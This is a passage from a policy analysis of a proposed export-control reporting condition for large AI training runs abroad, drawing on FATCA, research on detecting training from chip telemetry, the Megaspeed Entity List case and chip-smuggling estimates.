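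The government has made much less use of the reports. The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, not counting what banks and their customers spent. Its campaign against people with large undeclared accounts identified 405 who appeared to have broken the rules, but the IRS examined only 12 of them. Five of those 12 owed more tax or penalties, including $39.7 million in tax. Another 241 people received letters, most of which did not require an answer. Of these, 34 filed amended returns that added about $1.4 million.

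TIGTA also found that the IRS does not measure whether FATCA has improved compliance. IRS officials said that other parts of the agency used the data, but the officials could not show any figures. The IRS disagreed with much of the audit. It said the inspector general had failed to consider "fundamental aspects" of its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws*.

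Poor data was part of the problem. The IRS needs a taxpayer number to match a bank's report to a person's tax return, but almost half of the reports it had received by September 2017 had a missing or invalid number, according to GAO. Some customers had no number or would not give theirs to the bank. The problem persisted. The Tax Adviser's *IRS FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says* cites an audit published in 2022 that put the share at 56%.

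Even so, the bank reports helped the inspector general find a gap that taxpayers' own reports could not show. Comparing the two led the inspector general to conclude that people had filed only a fraction of the required forms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says*. BIS would want a second source on training runs for the same reason.

### Banks that turned Americans away

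Some banks decided that serving Americans was too much trouble. GAO interviewed more than 20 Americans subject to FATCA, as well as tax advisers and organizations, in the United States and five other countries. In four of the five foreign countries, interviewees said banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. One person lost checking, savings and money market accounts and had to find a local resident to co-sign a new one.

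Banks often earned little from these customers and feared penalties for mistakes. Small banks were more likely to refuse them. Some banks made exceptions for the rich, and one participant said banks in his country would accept an American with more than $500,000. These interviews cannot show how common the refusals were. Tax advisers and Treasury officials told GAO that banks had since become more willing to accept Americans, though problems remained.

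Data center operators would have less reason to refuse American AI developers. The 90-day training run in the earlier example uses about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay about $140 million, and few operators would give up that much revenue to avoid filing two reports. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, they would not have to report smaller customers.

An operator with plenty of other large customers might still prefer those it would not have to report, particularly if it feared losing future chips over a late report. The Treasury dealt with a similar problem by giving some low-risk local banks easier terms only if they did not discriminate against Americans. BIS could forbid an operator to refuse customers merely because it would have to report them.

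### Chips compared with dollar payments

The threat of a FATCA penalty does not expire, because a bank that stops reporting can lose 30% of each later interest payment. A data center, by contrast, can keep using its chips for years after the last shipment arrives, so BIS has the most influence before delivery.

BIS could spread that influence over time by licensing the chips in stages. For example, it could let the operator receive its 32,500 H100s in four shipments of about 8,100, each worth roughly $200 million at $25,000 per chip, and release each shipment only if the operator had filed its reports. But a developer planning a run of this size would want all the chips installed first, so the last shipment would probably arrive before the run began. After that, BIS would have to rely on the operator's need for repairs, spare parts and the next generation of chips.

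The 30% tax is also easier to apply, because American payers deduct it without waiting for an official to decide how serious a bank's violation was. BIS would have to choose between a fine it might not be able to collect and an order cutting off the operator's supplies. Such an order could also harm American customers, and BIS might hesitate to issue one over a single late report.

FATCA also reaches banks almost everywhere, because they hold American investments, whereas a license condition applies only where the chips need a license. If the United States had applied its withholding tax only to banks in Malaysia and the Gulf, Americans hiding money would have moved it to countries such as Norway.

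On the other hand, BIS would have far fewer companies to deal with. Only a small number of foreign data centers can hold 32,500 H100s. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, but many are likely to be smaller or to have other uses. Even if 200 qualified worldwide, FATCA would still have 600 times as many reporting institutions.

With so few companies, BIS could avoid many of the IRS's difficulties. An official could read every report and call the operator if something was missing. Few American developers can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so BIS would not need taxpayer numbers to tell them apart. But a missing report would matter more to BIS than to the IRS, which loses very little if one bank in 120,000 fails to report. A single data center could host the only training run that BIS needed to know about.

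### How host governments might respond

Host governments would probably ask for something in return. Under FATCA, the United States receives more information about its citizens' foreign accounts than it gives other countries about their residents' American accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*. Full reciprocity would require new legislation. A government that is asked to provide reports on American developers might likewise want reports from American data centers on training by its own companies.

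A host government might also ask for chips in return. The Gulf approvals of 2025 show that governments and companies will accept reporting requirements as part of a larger deal. Singapore has already raised "trusted access" for its companies, and BIS could offer faster licenses to countries that allow their operators to report. This benefit may cause less resentment than the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas did.

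A government could instead forbid its operators to report. BIS could respond by refusing licenses, but the harm to each side would depend on the country. In Malaysia, American cloud companies can receive chips without a license, so a ban on reporting would mainly harm Malaysian operators, who would lose business to their American competitors. The Malaysian government would have a reason to compromise, though it might also retaliate against the American companies.

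Norway would lose little by refusing, because its operators do not need licenses to serve American customers. BIS would have to persuade it, perhaps by arguing that both countries should know where the most powerful models are being trained. The EU already requires developers that sell in its market to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. European governments may therefore object less to the reporting itself than to an American agency collecting the information from their companies.

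Negotiations would take time. Congress enacted FATCA in March 2010, but the Treasury treated most of the agreements as in effect only from June 2014. BIS would need far fewer agreements, but a threshold that covers only the largest training runs today could cover many ordinary ones in four years.

### Whether operators could buy other chips

An operator that dislikes BIS's terms could look for chips from another country. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would not help, because AMD is also American. Most advanced chips from European or Asian designers would not help either, because the foreign direct product rule covers them. The main alternative is Chinese chips, especially Huawei's.

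Huawei's chips are powerful enough for large training runs. Its Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 40,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, compared with 32,500 H100s. The operator might need more than 40,000, because software for training on Nvidia's chips is more mature. It would also have to persuade Huawei to sell it that many chips when Chinese companies also want them.

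Chinese companies' purchases in 2026 suggest that Huawei's chips are still an imperfect substitute for Nvidia's. These companies have the best access to Huawei's products and strong political reasons to buy them. Yet ByteDance and Tencent took delivery of H200s in August, even though Nvidia had introduced that chip in 2023.

The Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports of the H200, so it evidently thinks its companies can manage with fewer American chips. But it may be willing to accept slower progress in exchange for independence from American suppliers. A commercial operator in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi has less reason to do the same.

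Chinese chips are hardly an option for American developers' training runs. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of US export controls. An American company would take a serious legal risk by training its most important model on them. An operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would escape BIS's reporting condition but would probably lose the American customers that the condition was about.

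The operator can avoid reporting more easily by buying the same Nvidia chips for a data center in another country. A Malaysian company that does not want to report its American customers can build its next data center in Norway, where it needs no license as long as it does not also serve large Chinese customers. The developer would get the same computing power without BIS receiving a report.

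## What an operator can see and what the US government can check

A reporting requirement works only if foreign operators can recognize a training run and BIS can check their reports. An operator's ordinary business records show who rented its chips and for how long, but seldom what the tenant did with them.

### What the operator knows about a tenant

The contract gives the operator the tenant's legal name, the number and type of chips, the dates and the price. The bank account used to pay the bills may also help show who is behind the deal. The training run in the earlier example would cost about $140 million, and an operator owed that much will usually look into the tenant's finances and owners before it reserves the chips. The remote access rule requires it to check for Chinese ownership anyway.

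Once the tenant has moved in, the operator meters the electricity, both to bill for it and to manage the cooling. It can also see how much data enters and leaves the building. What else it can see depends on what the tenant is renting:

- In colocation, the tenant brings its own servers and rents space, power, cooling and a network connection.
- In bare-metal rental, the operator owns the servers but hands over whole machines, and the tenant installs its own operating system.
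- In a managed cloud, the operator also runs the software that divides the machines among customers and starts their jobs.

| | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of chips | Only from what the tenant declares or staff notice | Yes | Yes |
| Hours of use | Roughly, from the power meter | Reserved hours exactly, actual use roughly | Yes |
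| Traffic between servers | Usually not | Usually, if the operator runs the internal network | Yes |
| The chips' own readings of load and memory | No | Limited, because the tenant controls the software | Usually |
| The model and its training data | No | No | Not normally |

Developers often rent whole machines for large training runs because they want full control over them. The operator then knows exactly which machines it has rented out but can see little of what happens on them.

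License conditions are harder to apply to colocation. The tenant receives the chips, so the building's owner may have no license and no conditions to meet. If an American developer installed its own 32,500 H100s in a rented hall in Malaysia, the developer would be the recipient, and BIS would depend on the exporter's shipment reports.

### From chip-hours to operations

The number of chips and the length of the rental limit how many operations a tenant could have performed. In the example, the limit is the 2.5 × 10^26 operations calculated earlier for 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that for 8-bit.

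The same arithmetic shows which customers an operator can ignore. Even if an H100 ran at its 8-bit peak the whole time, 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (1,978 trillion × 3,600) ≈ 14 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that is $28 million. A customer that spends less than that with an operator can't complete a run of 10^26 operations there. The operator would have to add up successive contracts with the same customer, but it could rule out nearly all its customers without asking about their work.

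For the few that remain, the ceiling is loose. The run in the example uses only 40% of the 16-bit ceiling and 20% of the 8-bit one. Electricity use narrows the range a little. The servers would draw about 41 megawatts at full load, so if the meter showed 15 megawatts for three months, most of the chips were probably idle. But a chip can use a lot of power while working inefficiently, so a high reading doesn't show how many operations the chips completed.

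The ceiling also can't distinguish training a model from serving it, which means running the finished model to answer users' questions. For a model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and serving takes about two. A developer could therefore use 10^26 operations to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens or to serve 50 trillion tokens to customers, and the operator's invoice could be the same in either case. Serving 50 trillion tokens over 90 days comes to about 560 billion a day, which is well within the range of a large AI service.

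Network traffic is a better clue, because a large training run keeps data moving across the whole cluster, while separate copies of a finished model exchange little data. An operator that runs the internal network could often notice the difference, but light traffic across the cluster could also mean that a tenant is training several smaller models side by side.

### Research on recognizing a training run

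Early proposals focused on the customer's identity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed this approach from banking. They expected some customers to split large projects into pieces below the reporting threshold, as money launderers do with deposits, and others to hide behind shell companies. Because few organizations wanted large amounts of advanced computing, they thought a government team could investigate companies and carry out spot checks.

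*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) concluded that cloud companies could roughly classify customers' workloads using data they already collect for billing. They could also ask customers to declare what they were running and compare the declarations with the data. The paper cited a 2022 experiment in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but warned that the result might not carry over to the largest training runs in working data centers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still considered it an open question whether providers could reliably tell if a training run exceeded a threshold, especially if the customer was trying to hide it.

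Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't expose the model or its data, and collecting them once a second doesn't slow the work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including training, serving models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and taught a program to pick out the training. The program was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and mistaking about 3% of other work for training.

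Over five rounds, they then designed ways to disguise training and retrained the program on the results. It learned to recognize every disguise it had seen but was worse at recognizing new ones. In the last round, they used knowledge of how the previous version worked to design the disguises, and the retrained program caught between 43% and 87% of the kinds it had not yet seen. When training was spread over several chips, it recognized at least 99.6% of disguised runs.

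Rahman and Tajdari explain why training is hard to hide. Calculating how to adjust a model takes about twice as much computation as running it, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same text. A tenant can spread this energy use over a longer period or mix it with other work, but the training then needs more chips or more time, which would be very expensive for a large run.

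These results are encouraging for an operator with a reporting duty, but the experiments were small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total, on machines with at most eight chips each, while the run in the example would use 70 million chip-hours. The program also detects only whether a chip is training. To estimate the size of the run, the operator would have to combine that result with the number of chips and hours, and would still get only an upper limit. The 3% false alarm rate matters less, because an operator with only a few customers above 14 million chip-hours could call each one and ask.

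The test also assumes that a tenant can't tamper with the readings. This fits a managed cloud, but in bare-metal rental the tenant controls the operating system that the operator would normally use to collect them. Trusting the readings is harder still if the operator itself wants to hide a run from the government. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would then need hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending them to the regulator and keeps anyone from replacing the monitoring software. They leave building that hardware to others.

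Training and serving may also become harder to tell apart as they converge technically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers already train models partly by having them produce many answers and learn from the better ones, and producing those answers looks much like serving. A reporting condition would have to specify whether producing answers for training counts toward the threshold.

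An operator can avoid many of these problems by asking the developer, as the illustrative condition given earlier allows. The operator then needs its measurements only to judge whether the answer is believable. Suppose the developer rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days and says it used 3 × 10^25 operations. That would be 12% of the chips' 16-bit ceiling, far below the 40% assumed for a well-run project. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as a failed run or a cluster used mostly for serving, but the operator could ask the developer to explain it.

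### Intermediaries and multiple providers

Screening works less well when several companies stand between the chips and the person using them. The operator may know only the cloud company that leases the chips, and the cloud company may know only a reseller. Each can answer questions truthfully without knowing the whole arrangement. Shell companies also make screening harder, because a shell company's registration may be genuine even though the contract doesn't name its real owner.

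A customer that rents from five operators may also stay below the threshold at each one. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to identify such customers, though competitors may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists. BIS could add up the figures if all the operators reported to it and the threshold was low enough for each rental to appear in a report. It would also have to recognize that the rentals belonged to the same customer.

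Large American developers commonly rent from more than one company because they need more chips than a single supplier can offer, so using several providers isn't necessarily a sign of evasion. BIS would therefore receive incomplete accounts of many ordinary projects and would need the developer's help to combine them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centers in Southeast Asia, shows how hard it can be to find out what happened to chips abroad. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. At $25,000 per chip, that would buy 184,000 H100s, more than five times the number needed for the training run in the example. The real number was probably lower, because the total includes servers and may include more expensive chips.

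According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

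The New York Times reported that BIS agents suspected Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), though The Next Web had not verified the report. The Times also reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents in August 2025, and that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its inquiry. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

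On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule does not say that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The companies now need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

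One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. It had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites another New York Times report, which said that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. This allegation is different from smuggling. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could usually rent chips to a Chinese customer without a license. Whether the arrangement broke the rules might depend on who had really bought the chips.

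Even with help from Singapore and Nvidia, the US government took at least two years to get from its first suspicions to the listing, including 17 months after the visit. The difficulty of gathering evidence may explain only part of the delay. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that BIS added no companies to the list between October 2025 and late June 2026, and reported that Commerce had paused export control actions affecting China during a trade truce.

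BIS may also have listed one of the companies under the wrong country. It put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry says it is not a Malaysian company, and Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary. Malaysia's investment agency plans to tell all data center operators in the country not to host or serve the listed companies. Where operators follow this advice, the listing will keep those companies out of their data centers, which BIS could not easily have achieved alone.

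Megaspeed was a data center company, the kind of business a license condition would rely on for information about its customers. If an operator is itself under suspicion, BIS has to look for other evidence, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a site inspection.

### Officers, inspections and penalties

BIS stations export control officers at American embassies and consulates to check how foreign companies use controlled items. It had 12 in June 2025 and planned to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* put the number at 25 and reported that BIS wanted more than 65. The request was part of a proposed $450 million budget for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. BIS also wanted 290 more enforcement agents. GAO found that the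 agency had no long-term plan for its staffing needs, though its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

Officers carry out "end-use checks", which are usually visits to see whether an item is where it should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. A House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki gives more than 1,400 in 60 countries for the year before. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of these officers all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than two a week. The checks covered everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, which means few officers can have spent long in any one data center.

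A short visit can still help establish whether the hardware is there. The 32,500 chips in the example would fill about 4,060 servers. If a tenth of the servers were missing and an officer asked to see 30 chosen at random by serial number, the officer would have a 96% chance of finding at least one gone. But even if every server were in place, the officer would not know who had used them in the past three months. To find out, the officer would need contracts, invoices and usage records, which the October 2024 program required approved operators to open to review.

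In its annual report, BIS puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The largest recent cases involved American companies. In July 2025, BIS announced a $95 million civil penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to a $252 million civil penalty, the legal maximum for its case.

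Even so, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said that the financial penalties in the Export Control Reform Act were not enough to deter offenders, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Inflation adjustments have raised the act's fixed limit of $300,000 per violation to about $374,000.

### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how much the system misses. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, based on public evidence and a probabilistic model. Part of the evidence comes from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips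 for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warns that these figures are probably unreliable because sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period. It estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total and enough for 20 clusters like the one in the example. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

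Another research organization, C4ADS (2026), compared Chinese government records with company records and trade data from Southeast Asia. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

The high end of Epoch's range is more than five times the low end, even though chips are physical objects with serial numbers and customs records. These methods are meant to find chips that have gone somewhere they shouldn't. They could not find an unreported American training run, because the chips would be where the operator said they were.

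### American developers and concealed Chinese buyers

An American developer is easier to identify than a concealed Chinese buyer. It can legally rent chips abroad, so it doesn't need a front company. Few American companies can spend $140 million on one training run, and most of those that can are well known. The spot checks that Egan and Heim proposed for large customers would be practical for such a small group.

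The government can also investigate a developer in the United States, where most of its managers, engineers and bank accounts are. Courts there can order it to produce records and pay fines. Hundreds of employees may know about a large run, and any of them could report it. By comparison, Liang reports that when The Straits Times visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company in November 2026, it found an interior design firm.

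An American developer's unreported run can be harder to detect than a Chinese buyer's violation. A Chinese buyer breaks the rules by getting chips, or by renting too many of them, so investigators can look for missing hardware or hidden owners. The American developer's run involves neither. Most of the warning signs that BIS has published would not apply to it, and operators have little reason to keep asking questions once they know the customer is American.

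Whether the developer cooperated would depend on the consequences of a report. If BIS only kept a confidential record, most developers would probably give an accurate estimate, since hiding the run would risk a scandal for little benefit. If a report could delay the run or lead to compulsory tests, a developer might be tempted to describe one large run as several smaller ones, or as ordinary service to customers. The operator often couldn't prove otherwise, particularly if it rented out bare machines.

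A license condition could make such a lie risky. The EAR prohibit false statements to BIS, whether made directly or through another person. A developer that gave its operator a false estimate, knowing that the operator would pass it on, could therefore face penalties in the United States even though it had no reporting duty of its own. BIS would still need evidence that the estimate was false. It could start with the operator's records of chips, hours and power, and then demand the developer's training logs, which would show how many operations the run had used.
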